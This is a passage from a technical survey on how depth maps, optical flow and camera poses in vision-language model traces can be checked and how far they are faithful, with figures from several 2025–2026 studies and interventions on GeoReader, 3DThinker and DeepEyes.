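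A person can check flow without depth or pose by having an extractor compute it from the first frame to the second, then separately from the second back to the first. The two flows should cancel. The cup's pixel moves from 420 to 395, so the backward flow at 395 should be 25 pixels to the right. If it is only 10, the round trip ends at 405, 15 pixels from where it started, and at least one of the two flow fields is wrong at that point.

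Both checks raise false alarms where one object covers another. As the camera slides, the cup hides a strip of wall that was visible in the first frame. Those wall pixels have no counterpart in the second frame, so their round trip doesn't end where it started, even when both flow fields are correct everywhere else. The checks can also pass when the estimates are wrong. On a blank white wall, every pixel resembles its neighbours, so a frame reprojected with the wrong depth will still match in colour.

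### Moving objects, mirrors, glass and blank walls

All the checks that use the projection formula assume that the scene is motionless. Suppose the ball, again 4 metres away, rolls 0.1 metres to the left while the camera slides 0.1 metres to the right. The ball moves 500 × 0.2 / 4 = 25 pixels in the image, the same as a motionless ball at 2 metres. A correct depth map therefore fails the check, while a map that wrongly puts the ball at 2 metres passes. To handle this, Xiao and colleagues estimate the probability that each tracked point is moving by itself, and leave out likely movers when they adjust the camera pose. A person can similarly check the pose against the table and the floor, but this doesn't verify the ball's depth.

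Mirrors cause more trouble, because the check can give the wrong answer even when only the camera moves. Suppose a flat mirror 2 metres away reflects a ball standing 2 metres in front of it. The reflection appears 4 metres from the camera and moves 12.5 pixels, exactly like a real ball at 4 metres. A depth map that wrongly shows a hole in the wall is therefore consistent with the flow and the pose, while a correct map, with a flat surface at 2 metres, is not. According to *Reflection-aware Generative Novel View Synthesis* (2026), the extractor DUSt3R tends to show a mirror as a hole, and Depth Anything 3 alternates between a hole and a flat surface. A tape measure would show which map is correct, but a depth sensor may not, because sensors measure the path of the light by way of the mirror (*When Depth Lies*, 2026).

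With glass there are two true distances at every pixel, one to the pane and one to the scene behind it, and a depth map has room for only one. Xu and colleagues collected 3,161 photographs of glass and marked two points in each. In 1,378 of them, the point that is nearer on the glass is further away in the scene behind. The order of the two points in an extractor's map then reveals which surface it followed:

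| Extractor | Followed the glass | Followed the scene behind |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V1, large | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| DPT | 10.2% | 89.8% |
| Depth Anything V2, large, outdoor version | 36.2% | 63.8% |
| Depth Anything V2, large | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Depth Pro | 67.6% | 32.4% |
| Depth Anything V2, large, indoor version | 69.6% | 30.4% |

Two versions of the same extractor, tuned on different scenes, thus tend to give different distances, one to the glass and the other to what is behind it. Even a single network's output can change between the two. When Xu and colleagues applied an edge-emphasising filter to the photographs, the share of cases in which the large Depth Anything V2 gave the distance to the glass fell from 65.3 to 15.9 per cent. A person can't tell from a depth map of a shop window alone which distance it shows, so "which object is nearer?" may have two defensible answers.

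An extractor can also be inaccurate about the surface the user wants. *Marigold V2* (2026) reports an average error of 13.7 per cent for depth behind glass, which extra training on layered scenes reduced to 8.2 per cent. It attributes the original error to training data that sometimes recorded the distance to the pane instead. Transparent objects also make flow ambiguous, because a bottle and the wall behind it move differently in the same pixels. In examples from *Learning Optical Flow with Task-Oriented Feature Adaptation* (2026), the improved flow follows the bottle.

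How much such surfaces matter depends on where one looks. Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Proven*, ran the small version of Depth Anything V2 on 654 photographs of rooms. They first gave each map the scale and shift that fitted best, then counted a pixel as failed if its depth was still wrong by a factor of more than 1.25. Only 2.7 per cent of pixels failed, but they were unevenly distributed:

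| Kind of surface | Failure rate compared with other labelled pixels |
|---|---|
| Mirrors, windows and other reflective things | 10.6 times |
| Edges where one object hides another | 6.2 times |
| Thin parts of objects | 2.2 times |
| Walls and ceilings | 0.44 times |

Some of the failures on mirrors and windows may be sensor errors, because the sensor supplied the "true" depth. The failures at edges are mostly small. When Ali and colleagues excused any pixel whose correct depth appeared within two pixels of the right place, about two thirds of the failures labelled as edges disappeared. Someone comparing a map with a photograph can reasonably allow an outline to be a pixel or two off.

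Walls and ceilings did better than the rest, even though blank surfaces cause trouble in reprojection. A learned extractor can presumably recognise a wall and make it flat without matching any detail. Flow has to match points between frames, and *NSFlow* (2026) marks regions with little texture as hard to track. When depth and flow disagree on a blank wall, the flow is therefore more likely to be wrong.

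An average over the whole picture hides most of these errors, so it is little help in judging the depth of a cup in front of a mirror. *OptiGeo* (2026) reports an average error of only 2.9 per cent for Depth Anything 3 on photographs that contain transparent objects, but adds that failures cluster around glass doors, mirrors and containers and may leave the rest of the scene intact. On Booster, a benchmark of shiny and transparent surfaces, Wei and colleagues found that Depth Anything 3 put 71.8 per cent of pixels within 25 per cent of the true distance, compared with 91.9 per cent on an ordinary indoor collection. The surfaces can't be the only cause of the gap, because Wei and colleagues didn't correct for scale and the model scored even lower on two other indoor collections. *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth* (2025), the report on a contest for such surfaces, found that the entries could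 handle an oven door but still struggled with mirrors and water.

### Tracing wrong answers back to their geometry

Checks of this kind are useful for diagnosis if they separate bad geometry from bad reasoning. Li and colleagues give several examples in the appendix to their paper. Their model, GeoReader, is a vision-language model that receives depth maps and camera poses from Depth Anything 3 as extra input tokens. For each example they print the estimated geometry beside the answer:

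| Question | Correct geometry | Estimate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| View from a described position, first room | Turns of 90° and 180° | 98° and 177° | Right |
| View from a described position, second room | Turns of 90° and 180° | 50° and 124° | Wrong |
| Is the table or the bookcase closer? | Table closer | Table 2.4 m, bookcase 6.7 m | Right |
| Is the car or the trailer closer? | Trailer closer | Car 21.1 m, trailer 25.1 m | Wrong |
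| What is behind the viewer in the second photograph? | About a quarter turn | 76° | Wrong |

In both rooms, according to the question, the second photograph faces 90 degrees to the right of the first, and the third faces 180 degrees away from the first. In the first room, the estimated camera turns were only a few degrees off, and the model correctly named the window visible in the third photograph.

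In the second room, the question was what lies to the right of someone facing the same way as the first photograph. That direction is 90 degrees, so the correct answer is the window in the second photograph. But the extractor had put the second photograph at 50 degrees and the third at 124, which made the third closer to 90 (34 degrees away, compared with 40). GeoReader answered with the study table and black chair in the third photograph.

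A person can find this fault without measuring anything, because the question gives the correct turns. The model had the same sentence in its input and could have answered from it, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model relied on the wrong pose instead. It might have confused the photographs for some other reason, and Li and colleagues describe the example as a wrong response "alongside" a pose error. One could test this by replacing 50 and 124 with 90 and 180 and asking again with everything else unchanged.

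In the same way, the extractor reversed the order of the car and the trailer, and the model's answer matched the reversed order. At distances beyond 20 metres, a person might not notice the reversal from the colours of a depth map, but could see it in the photograph if one vehicle partly hides the other or if the ground under each is visible.

In the last example, the geometry was roughly right. The estimated turn of 76 degrees is close to a quarter turn, yet GeoReader answered "light blue bedding and pillows" when the correct answer was the fridge. The bedding would have been correct for someone standing at the first photograph's viewpoint. Checking the pose therefore suggests that the error probably came from how the model used the pose rather than from the extractor. Li and colleagues selected these examples as illustrations, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often a wrong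 answer has a visible geometric cause.

### Who does the checking?

A person can apply the formula to a cup and a ball in a minute, but not to every pixel of a long video. Ordinary software can check every pixel if it has the camera's internal parameters, which many videos lack. The result would be a map of mismatches, and a person would still have to decide whether each one came from an error, a mirror or a rolling ball.

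One could leave that decision to another vision-language model. Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026) tested a related skill in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*. They started from three computer-rendered views of the same room. In the second view, they replaced one object, such as a chair, with the same object as seen from the third view, so that it faced a direction inconsistent with the camera's movement. People and models saw the original first view, with letters on its objects, next to the altered second view, and had to pick the inconsistent object.

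On 615 such pairs, people chose correctly 84.8 per cent of the time. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 34.2 per cent, and random guessing would score 7.9 per cent. GPT-5 did no better at its highest reasoning setting, where it scored 30.2 per cent. When Khangaonkar and colleagues left the second view unaltered, so that nothing was inconsistent, GPT-5 still picked the designated object 13.7 per cent of the time. Qwen3-VL, an open model with eight billion parameters, picked it 22.0 per cent of the time, against 27.6 per cent when the object really was inconsistent. The models evidently favoured the designated objects partly for some other reason, so the comparison with random guessing somewhat overstates their ability to spot inconsistencies.

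The researchers also checked whether models were just detecting traces of the editing. They cut an object out and pasted the same view of it back, which leaves the editing marks but no inconsistency. The models picked that object about as often as in the untouched pictures, so the marks don't explain their scores.

All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the 34 per cent figure doesn't show what current models can do. The task also used pictures of rooms, not depth maps, flow fields or poses. The experiment did not allow for models that can run code, which could calculate the predicted flow instead of judging it by eye. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that answers spatial questions well can also check another model's geometry.

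People did well at this task, but an impossible chair in a picture is easier to spot than an impossible patch of colour in a flow field. No published user study appears to have tested whether depth maps or flow fields in a trace help people catch or predict a vision-language model's errors. The closest evidence comes from Ali and colleagues, who asked five raters to explain an extractor's errors in 300 regions where the depth map had failed. For each region, the raters saw the whole photograph and four close-ups showing the colours, the true depth, the predicted depth and the error. They then chose the main cause from a short list that included reflections, poor lighting and thin objects.

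The raters agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They most often disagreed about whether a failure came from a thin object or from the edge of an object, which is understandable because most of the failed regions were narrow bands along edges. The sample was small, and three of the raters co-wrote the paper. The other two spent only about four seconds on each region, and more careful raters might have agreed more.

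Ali and colleagues also tested whether identifying the cause of an error helps to fix it. They used an automatic labeller to mark failures as caused by edges, then retrained part of the extractor with extra weight on those regions. Errors at edges fell in the training pictures but rose in new ones. The labels matched the raters' consensus on causes barely better than chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether diagnosis helps in general. The raters could see the true depth next to the prediction, which someone reading a model's trace usually can't.

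## Does the model read a depth map the way a person does?

A vision-language model that receives a depth map as a picture encodes it like any photograph. Suppose the map shows a cup at 2 metres and a ball at 4. To learn from the map that the cup is nearer, the model has to infer that the colours mean distance, which end of the colour scale is near, and which shape is the cup. It can fail at any of these and still give an answer, but a person who finds the map in a trace will usually assume that the model interpreted it the same way they do.

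### Depth maps as pictures

Vo, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown*, tested this with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. They asked it seven sets of spatial questions, each question once with the original photograph and once with a depth map in its place. A depth sensor produced the maps for two sets, and an extractor estimated them for the other five.

| Question set | Source of the depth map | Correct with the photograph | Correct with the depth map alone |
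|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Depth V2 | Sensor | 75.5% | 89.8% |
| KITTI | Sensor | 82.6% | 86.9% |
| BLINK, relative depth | Extractor | 80.7% | 53.2% |
| CV-Bench, depth and distance | Extractor | 92.8% | 70.1% |
| VSR, depth | Extractor | 83.1% | 59.6% |
| EmbSpatial | Extractor | 69.3% | 52.9% |
| 3DSR-Bench | Extractor | 60.7% | 54.2% |

Sensor maps improved accuracy and estimated maps reduced it, but the questions also differed between the two groups of test sets. Questions in the two sensor sets involve comparing regions of the image, and the correct answers for NYU also came from the sensor. A short program that averaged the depth over each region would be right almost every time, so at 89.8 per cent the model read these maps fairly well, but not perfectly. Questions in the other five sets are about particular objects or marked points. A person would also struggle to find "the mug" in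 a depth map alone. Accuracy did not recover when Vo and colleagues drew boxes around the objects on the maps, so losing track of the objects' positions probably isn't the main cause of the drop.

Most traces show the depth map next to the photograph, so testing the two together is more relevant. Adding the map barely changed accuracy, which went from 69.3 to 69.4 per cent on EmbSpatial and from 92.8 to 92.1 per cent on CV-Bench.

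Redmond, Tito Cruz and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in *MaRiO*. Their benchmark shows the same scene from the positions of two or three observers. For 472 questions about distance, they added a depth map of each view after the colour pictures. The score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older open model, fell from 53.2 to 39.8 per cent, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 61.9 to 48.3. The scores of two LLaVA models changed by less than three points.

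To test whether extra pictures distract a model whatever they contain, Redmond and colleagues replaced the depth maps with second copies of the colour views. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost only 1.8 points, so most of its fall with depth maps came from something about the maps themselves. However, the researchers had added the maps without changing the prompt to explain what they were, and a person given unexplained maps might have been confused too.

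Another result from Vo and colleagues suggests that a model can treat a depth map as additional scenery. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B to describe ordinary photographs, a task that doesn't need depth. When the model had only the photograph, 11.2 per cent of its descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't there, and adding a depth map raised this to 40.0 per cent.

### When the photograph overrides the map

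Models can also judge distance from an object's vertical position in the picture. When objects stand on the same floor, the further one usually appears higher, closer to the horizon. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, found that this cue gives the right answer to 80.9 per cent of EmbSpatial's depth questions and the wrong answer to 10.7 per cent, with the rest too close to call. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model in the same family, correctly answered 73.3 per cent of the questions where the cue was right but only 41.7 per cent of those where it was wrong.

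A cup on a high shelf 2 metres away and a ball on the floor 4 metres away would belong to the second group. The cup is nearer but higher in the picture. A person would expect a correct depth map of this scene to be enough to tell which object is nearer.

Vo and colleagues tested such cases with sensor depth. They divided the questions by whether vertical position gave the right answer, then compared accuracy with the depth map alone and with the map plus the photograph. Adding the photograph did little harm when vertical position was right, but lowered accuracy by 33.5 points when it was wrong. The model had the same correct map both times, so it could use the map when it had nothing else but largely stopped doing so once it also had the photograph. Vertical position is visible in the depth map too, so the model had that cue in both conditions, but the photograph seems to have brought back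 its usual way of judging distance.

Depth maps can change a model's answers even when the model also has the photograph. *When Depth Lies* reports that in scenes with mirrors, adding depth maps made models markedly worse at judging whether a movement risked a collision. The paper attributes this to the models treating the false depth in the mirror as reliable. A person would see the mirror in the photograph and discount that part of the map.

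### The same depth in words

Vo and colleagues then gave the model depth in a sentence. Their method finds the average estimated depth inside each object's box, compares the averages and adds a line such as "the chair appears closer than the table" to the question. The model gets the photograph and the sentence but never the map. They compared this with other ways of supplying depth to Qwen3-VL-8B:

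| What the model received | EmbSpatial | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 69.3% | 92.8% |
| Photograph and depth map | 69.4% | 92.1% |
| Photograph and each object's depth as a number | 53.8% | 83.9% |
| Photograph and depth order in words | 73.9% | 93.7% |

All the depth information came from the same extractor, so the map contained what the model needed to gain 4.6 points on EmbSpatial, but the model did not get it from the map. The sentence does make the task much easier, because the two objects have already been found and compared. When the question is which of two things is nearer, the sentence practically gives the answer.

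Bare numbers did the most harm, possibly because a larger value here means a nearer surface. A model that took the values for distances in metres would reverse the order of near and far surfaces. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that a number in a trace may not mean the same thing to the model as to the reader.

### From pictures to grids of text

Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*, keep more of the map. They convert an extractor's output into structured text that they call a Perception Program. For depth, the conversion has three steps:

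1. Divide the depth map into a square grid.
2. For each cell, write its number, its position in the picture, and the smallest and largest depth values inside it.
3. For neighbouring cells whose average depths differ by more than a small margin, add a line stating which is in front.

For optical flow, the software averages the horizontal motion in each cell and writes "left" or "right". For points matched between two pictures, it writes the coordinates of each pair.

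They tested several models on tasks from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. In the flow task, the model is given two frames of a video and has to determine whether the camera moved left or right. In the depth task, it has to pick the nearest of three to five marked points. This is a harder version of BLINK's depth task, made by Bigverdi and colleagues.

| Model and task | Pictures only | With the extractor's picture | With the text |
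|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, flow | 41.4% | 45.1% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, depth | 52.4% | 65.1% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3VL-4B, flow | 45.9% | 67.7% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3VL-4B, depth | 47.0% | 42.4% | 61.0% |
| InternVL3.5-4B, flow | 45.9% | 75.2% | 94.7% |
| InternVL3.5-4B, depth | 40.6% | 37.9% | 69.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 48.1 to 33.8 per cent with the flow picture and rose to 63.9 per cent with the text.

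These gains overstate the effect of changing pictures into words. In the flow task, the software decides the direction in each cell, so the model only has to identify the more common word. In the depth task, the researchers also wrote out the coordinates of the marked points, so the model did not have to locate them. The extractor's errors carry over into the text.

Janjua and colleagues also tested directly how well a model reads a depth map. They showed GPT-5 Mini five depth maps, each with its Perception Program, then asked it to fill in the missing depth values in the program for a new map. They scored how well the model ordered the cells from near to far using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The order was reasonably good on a three-by-three grid, but the score fell quickly towards zero on finer grids. GPT-5 Mini apparently got a rough layout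 from the map but little of the detail that a person can see in it.

### How colour encodes motion

Optical flow is harder to read than depth because each pixel has two numbers and the picture has to show both. Usually, hue shows the direction and the strength of the colour shows the speed. Red commonly means motion to the right, yellow down, blue-green left and violet up, with intermediate hues for the directions in between. Anything that isn't moving is white.

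In the example with the sliding camera, the cup moves 25 pixels to the left and the ball 12.5. Both are blue-green, but the ball is paler. A person can see that they move in the same direction, but hardly anyone could tell from the shade that the cup moves exactly twice as fast. Many programs also give the strongest colour to the fastest motion in the picture. If a bird in the same picture moves 100 pixels, the cup and the ball both fade towards white, although their motion is unchanged. Programs can also use different colour wheels, so a person needs the key.

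Like a person, a model has to be told what the colours in a flow picture mean, and then has to apply that rule. The supplement to *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* prints Qwen3VL's reasoning on one such picture. The prompt explained that warm colours often indicate motion to the right and cool colours motion to the left, and it included a worked example. The model's reasoning repeated this rule, raised the possibility that the picture had a "sort of blueish hue", went on to "assume" a standard colour wheel, and described a blue background with a lighter, perhaps orange, area in the middle. After using almost all of its 8,192 tokens, the model answered "right", although under the rule a mostly blue picture means left.

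As well as decoding the colours, the reader must know whether the camera slid past the scene or circled an object. When a camera slides to the right past a table, the objects on it shift left in the picture. In the BLINK videos, however, the camera circles an object. A camera circling to the right has to turn left to keep the object in view, and this turn makes the background move right in the picture. That is why the prompt equates flow to the right with a camera moving right. Someone who applied the rule for a sliding camera would get the wrong answer even if they decoded every colour correctly.

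The supplement includes a text trace for a similar question. The model lists the word in each cell of a ten-by-ten grid, counts 93 "left" and 7 "right", and correctly answers that the camera moved left. A reader can check that count in a minute. In the other trace, a reader can see that the model was guessing about the colours, but it's much harder to tell what it got from the picture.

### Depth inside the model

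A model that gives the wrong answer with a correct depth map beside it may have no information about the depth of the scene. Researchers can check this with a probe, a small, simple classifier trained on the network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. If the probe can predict from the activations which object is nearer, they contain that information in a form that is easy to extract.

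Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, built theirs as follows. They averaged the activations at the image patches that object A covers, giving a vector c_A, and did the same for object B. The probe then computes

p(A is nearer) = σ(w · (c_A − c_B) + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. They trained the probe on computer-rendered scenes in which neither an object's apparent size nor its height in the picture predicted which was nearer, so it could not succeed by learning either cue.

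They then tested Qwen3-VL-8B on scenes in which the nearer object was higher in the picture. The probe gave the right order in 99.0 per cent of them, but the model itself answered only 42.8 per cent correctly, worse than guessing. When the nearer object looked smaller than the further one, the model answered 50.2 per cent correctly, compared with 94.4 per cent when size and height agreed with depth. All eleven models in the study did worse when a cue was misleading. The effect was smaller on real photographs, with 75.0 per cent correct when height was misleading and 89.2 per cent when both cues agreed.

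A model can have the right information and still answer wrongly. As a simplified example, suppose the cup's and ball's activations differ by two numbers, one for depth and one for height in the picture, and positive values favour the cup as the nearer object. For the cup on the high shelf, the numbers might be +1 and −1. A probe with weights 1 and 0 uses only the first number and gets +1, which correctly favours the cup. If the model's later layers use weights of 0.3 and 1, they get 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which favours the ball. With the cup low on the table, both numbers are +1 and both calculations favour the cup. The model doesn't have to weigh its activations the way the probe does.

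When Zou and Marttinen strengthened the depth signal inside the model, accuracy on the scenes with misleading height rose from 42.8 to 71.4 per cent. Changes in random directions had no such effect. In Gemma-4-12B, another open model, the same method raised accuracy only from 34.0 to 37.6 per cent, although the depth order could be decoded with a probe there too.

Adding a depth map as an extra input raised accuracy to 51.8 per cent when height was misleading, but lowered it slightly to 48.6 per cent when size was misleading, and from 94.4 to 88.8 per cent when both cues were right. The model's activations already contained the depth order, so supplying it again as a picture did little to make the model rely on depth.

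### What a probe can miss

A probe may succeed because of something other than the picture. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another, then replaced the picture with a plain grey one and asked again. Each question had two options, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Relation | Probe | Model with the picture | Model with a grey picture |
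|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The model clearly used the picture to answer questions about left and right, but the picture made no difference to its answers about above and below, where the probe did best. Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe was detecting the model's habit of answering "above". But a fixed habit couldn't distinguish one question from another, so the probe probably also used the objects named in the question, since lamps are usually above tables. It may also have found visual information that the model didn't use. Zou and Marttinen's control is a better test of whether a probe's signal comes from the image, because they gave the probe itself activations from grey pictures. Its accuracy on photographs where height was a misleading cue fell from 82.6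 to 40.3 per cent, so their depth signal did come from the image.

The model did worse on "in front or behind" questions with the picture than without it, so it was using the picture but getting the direction backwards. Liao and colleagues found this pattern in most of the fourteen models they tested, but only for questions about front and back from the camera's perspective. The same Qwen model did well on another benchmark that asked which object was closer to the camera, so it may have understood "in front" differently from the people who wrote the questions.

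A probe's results also depend on what researchers train it to predict. Vo and colleagues trained one to predict the depth of each patch in Qwen3-VL, and its average error grew twelvefold from the first layer of the language model to the last. Zou and Marttinen could read the depth order of two objects at every layer, with over 97 per cent accuracy on rendered scenes. Both results can be right, because ordering two objects is easier than predicting a depth for every patch, and averaging over an object reduces noise.

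### Numbers and maps for stronger models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on rendered scenes, at low reasoning effort. In one scene, a cube can pass between two other objects, because it is 1.12 units wide on the ground and the gap is 1.85. The cube looks wider than the gap in the image, at 132 pixels to 60, because it is much nearer to the camera. All three models answered that the cube would not fit.

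Across five kinds of relation, the models were 18 to 37 points more accurate when the flat picture suggested the right answer than when it suggested the wrong one. Some of the misleading items were also hard for other reasons, and excluding the two relations most affected by this reduced the difference to 7 to 29 points. When Dan supplied the objects' ground coordinates as text, with a definition of each relation, the models answered 99 to 100 per cent of the questions correctly. They could evidently reason about the layout but had trouble recovering it from the picture.

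These models used numbers in text almost perfectly, whereas Qwen3-VL-8B did worse with numbers than without. They are much stronger than it, and ground coordinates are easier to use than raw depth values because they already describe the layout. Pictures can also work. With a to-scale overhead map of the scene, the difference between helpful and misleading items shrank to between 4 and 5.3 points on the medium-difficulty scenes. Such a map shows widths and gaps directly, so neither a person nor a model has to convert colours into distances.

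### What a person loses when depth becomes text

A person can read "the cup is closer than the ball" without a colour key, and models often use such text better than the map itself. But the sentence leaves out the detail needed to check distances against displacements. A Perception Program for flow describes both the cup's displacement of 25 pixels and the ball's displacement of 12.5 pixels as "left". If the flow field had wrongly shown the ball moving 30 pixels, the text would be the same, and a reader could not detect the error from it.

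A grid of numbers keeps more, but it can still lose small objects. If a 640 by 480 pixel picture is divided into a ten by ten grid, each cell measures 64 by 48 pixels, so a cup 25 pixels wide fills only part of one cell. If the cup is 2 metres away and the wall behind it is 5 metres away, the text gives a range of 2 to 5 metres for that cell, without showing what is at 2 metres or where in the cell it is.

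A trace can include both the full depth map and a sentence that software computes from it, with only the sentence given to the model. A person can then check the map against the scene and the sentence against the map. The trace must show which one the model received, because a reader who sees only the map will assume the model had details that it never received.

Even a sentence that the model did receive may not explain its answer. On 17.6 per cent of the CV-Bench questions, the extractor got the depth order wrong, so the sentence that Vo and colleagues added was wrong too. Qwen3-VL-8B still answered 84.4 per cent of those questions correctly, about six percentage points less than with the photograph alone. The model's answer therefore often contradicted a sentence that any reader of the trace would have taken as its reason.

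## Does the answer change when the visual step is changed?

Qwen3-VL-8B could contradict a misleading sentence because it also had the photograph. To measure how much an answer depends on a step, an investigator has to separate the step's effect from what the model gets directly from the photograph.

### Two routes to an answer

Let X be the input (the pictures and the question), Z the step (for example a depth map) and Y the answer. The input shapes the step, and the step may shape the answer. But most current systems keep the original picture in view, so the input can also shape the answer directly:

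X → Z → Y

X → Y

Researchers write do(Z = z′) for an intervention that replaces the step with another value z′ and leaves X alone. Its effect on accuracy is

effect = P(Y correct | X, do(Z = z′)) − P(Y correct | X, Z)

The meaning of the result depends on the choice of z′:

- Removing the step tests whether the answer needs something that the model can't get from the input.
- Swapping in a well-formed step with different content tests whether the answer follows the content. The most informative swap is one that implies a particular wrong answer.
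- Corrupting the step, for instance with noise or errors, tests whether damage to it matters. The result mixes the loss of information with the model's reaction to damaged input.

Suppose the video and the depth map both show that the red cup is nearer than the blue ball, and the swapped map puts the ball nearer. Four imaginary models would answer as follows:

| How the model uses the map | Map removed | Map swapped |
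|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Red cup | Red cup |
| Uses it to confirm what the picture shows | Red cup | Red cup |
| Trusts it over the picture | Red cup | Blue ball |
| Has no other source of depth | A guess | Blue ball |

Removing the depth map changes the answer only if the model has no other source of depth information. Replacing it with a different map also changes the answer if the model relies on the map over the image. Neither test can distinguish a model that ignores the map from one that uses it as confirmation, unless the investigator also records the model's confidence.

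Accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change, for example when a swap makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right.

### Camera poses in GeoReader

GeoReader provides the most direct test of a geometric step. In one case, its wrong answer about a room matched a wrong camera pose. Li and colleagues also deliberately changed the poses across a whole benchmark.

GeoReader takes in geometry as follows:

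1. Software divides each photograph into patches and describes each patch with a row of numbers. The 20 numbers for camera pose include the direction in which the camera sees the patch and how far the camera has moved since the first photograph. The five for depth include the logarithm of the distance plus one.
2. A small network called a Reader condenses all the rows for a photograph into a single token. There is one Reader for pose and another for depth.
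3. To train the Readers, Li and colleagues freeze the vision-language model and have it describe the geometry in words, such as "turns left by about 23 degrees". Training adjusts only the Reader, until its tokens let the model write the right description.
4. They then freeze the Readers and train the vision-language model to answer spatial questions, with the geometric tokens placed after the question.

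The token that the model finally receives is

b + g · P(z)

where z is the Reader's output, P a learned conversion, g a strength between 0 and 1 that depends on the question, and b a learned placeholder that contains no geometry.

Li and colleagues tested a model with three billion parameters and took the camera poses from annotations, so extractor errors could not affect the results. They kept the model, photographs and questions the same and changed the poses in two ways. Zeroing sets g · P(z) to zero and leaves only the placeholder. Shuffling gives each photograph the pose of another photograph from the same question. They ran both tests on all 1,050 questions of MindCube-Tiny, a test set from the MindCube benchmark.

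| Poses | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 937 | 89.2% |
| Zeroed | 811 | 77.2% |
| Shuffled | 663 | 63.1% |

Many of the answers depend on the poses. Shuffling the poses turned at least 274 right answers into wrong ones. It also lowered accuracy more than zeroing them did, so the wrong poses misled the model as well as depriving it of useful information. This happened even though the model still had the photographs, which conflicted with those poses.

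The photographs also contributed to the model's accuracy. Without any poses, the model still got 77.2 per cent of answers right, compared with 68.6 per cent for the same base model trained on the same questions but never given geometry. As with the camera poses in Ψ-0.6, the averages don't show which answers needed the photographs.

The effect of shuffling probably didn't come from the input looking odd to the model, because Li and colleagues rebuilt all the patch descriptions from the reordered poses, so each token had the usual form. Zeroing may have been stranger for the model, which had presumably always had poses during this training. The counts don't show whether the new wrong answers were the ones the shuffled poses implied, which would be the clearest sign that the model was following them.

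This evidence concerns camera poses, not depth maps, and comes from a benchmark where viewpoint matters a great deal. On six other benchmarks, Li and colleagues compared training with estimated poses and depth to the same training without geometry. Adding geometry raised accuracy from 56.7 to 59.6 per cent on questions about sizes, distances and camera motion, and from 67.3 to 67.5 per cent on the rest. Because these gains are small, answers on these benchmarks may depend much less on the geometry.

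A person can read a pose as an angle and a distance, but the model receives it as a vector of 2,048 numbers. When Li and colleagues instead put the same geometry into the prompt as sentences, which a person can read in full, accuracy on MindCube-Tiny was 81.0 per cent, about eight points lower than with the tokens.

### Latent tokens in 3DThinker

Li and colleagues ran similar interventions on 3DThinker, a model that produces its own geometric tokens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Think with 3D*, trained it to write some reasoning, then produce a series of latent tokens, then continue in words to the answer. A network called a projector converts the latent tokens, together with features of the pictures, into a set of predicted features F_proj. Training compares these with the features F_3D that VGGT, an extractor of 3D geometry, computes from the same pictures. The loss is the squared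 difference:

‖F_proj − F_3D‖²

VGGT's features describe a 3D scene, so researchers can use the projector to recover a 3D point cloud from the tokens. Chen and colleagues write that 3DThinker "overcomes the lack of interpretability in latent reasoning".

Li and colleagues replaced the latent tokens with zeros, and then with tokens the model had produced for a different scene and a question with a different correct option.

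| Latent tokens | Right answers out of 1,050 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 658 | 62.7% |
| Zeroed | 660 | 62.9% |
| From another question | 646 | 61.5% |

Zeroing the tokens made no difference to accuracy, and swapping them led to twelve fewer correct answers. The training helps explain this result. One part of the loss rewards tokens that resemble VGGT's features, and another rewards the right words. Neither requires the words to depend on the tokens, because the model can also produce the right words from the pictures.

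The comparison with GeoReader is not quite fair. Chen and colleagues train 3DThinker in two stages and have released only the model from the first. The second stage rewards correct answers and raises the published score to 75.2 per cent, and it may also make the model's answers depend more on its latent tokens. The swaps differed too. GeoReader's shuffled poses came from the same question, which made them plausible but misleading, while 3DThinker's swapped tokens described an unrelated scene. Li and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own system. None of this changes the finding that the first-stage model scored as well with its latent tokens zeroed as with them intact.

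*Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model may also largely ignore features from a geometry extractor when developers merge them into its visual tokens.

### Wrong crops and unchanged answers

Most other causal tests of visual steps concern crops. The models DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner can zoom in on part of a picture while they reason. The crop becomes part of the trace, so a person can see what the model supposedly examined.

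Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced these crops with wrong ones by randomly moving and resizing the crop's frame until it barely overlapped the original. In a separate test, they left the crops unchanged and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the written reasoning. The questions came from V*, a benchmark about small objects in detailed pictures, and HR-Bench, which uses very high-resolution pictures.

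| Model and benchmark | Change with wrong crops (points) | Change with mistakes in the text (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* | −1.05 | −13.09 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | −0.75 | −13.25 |
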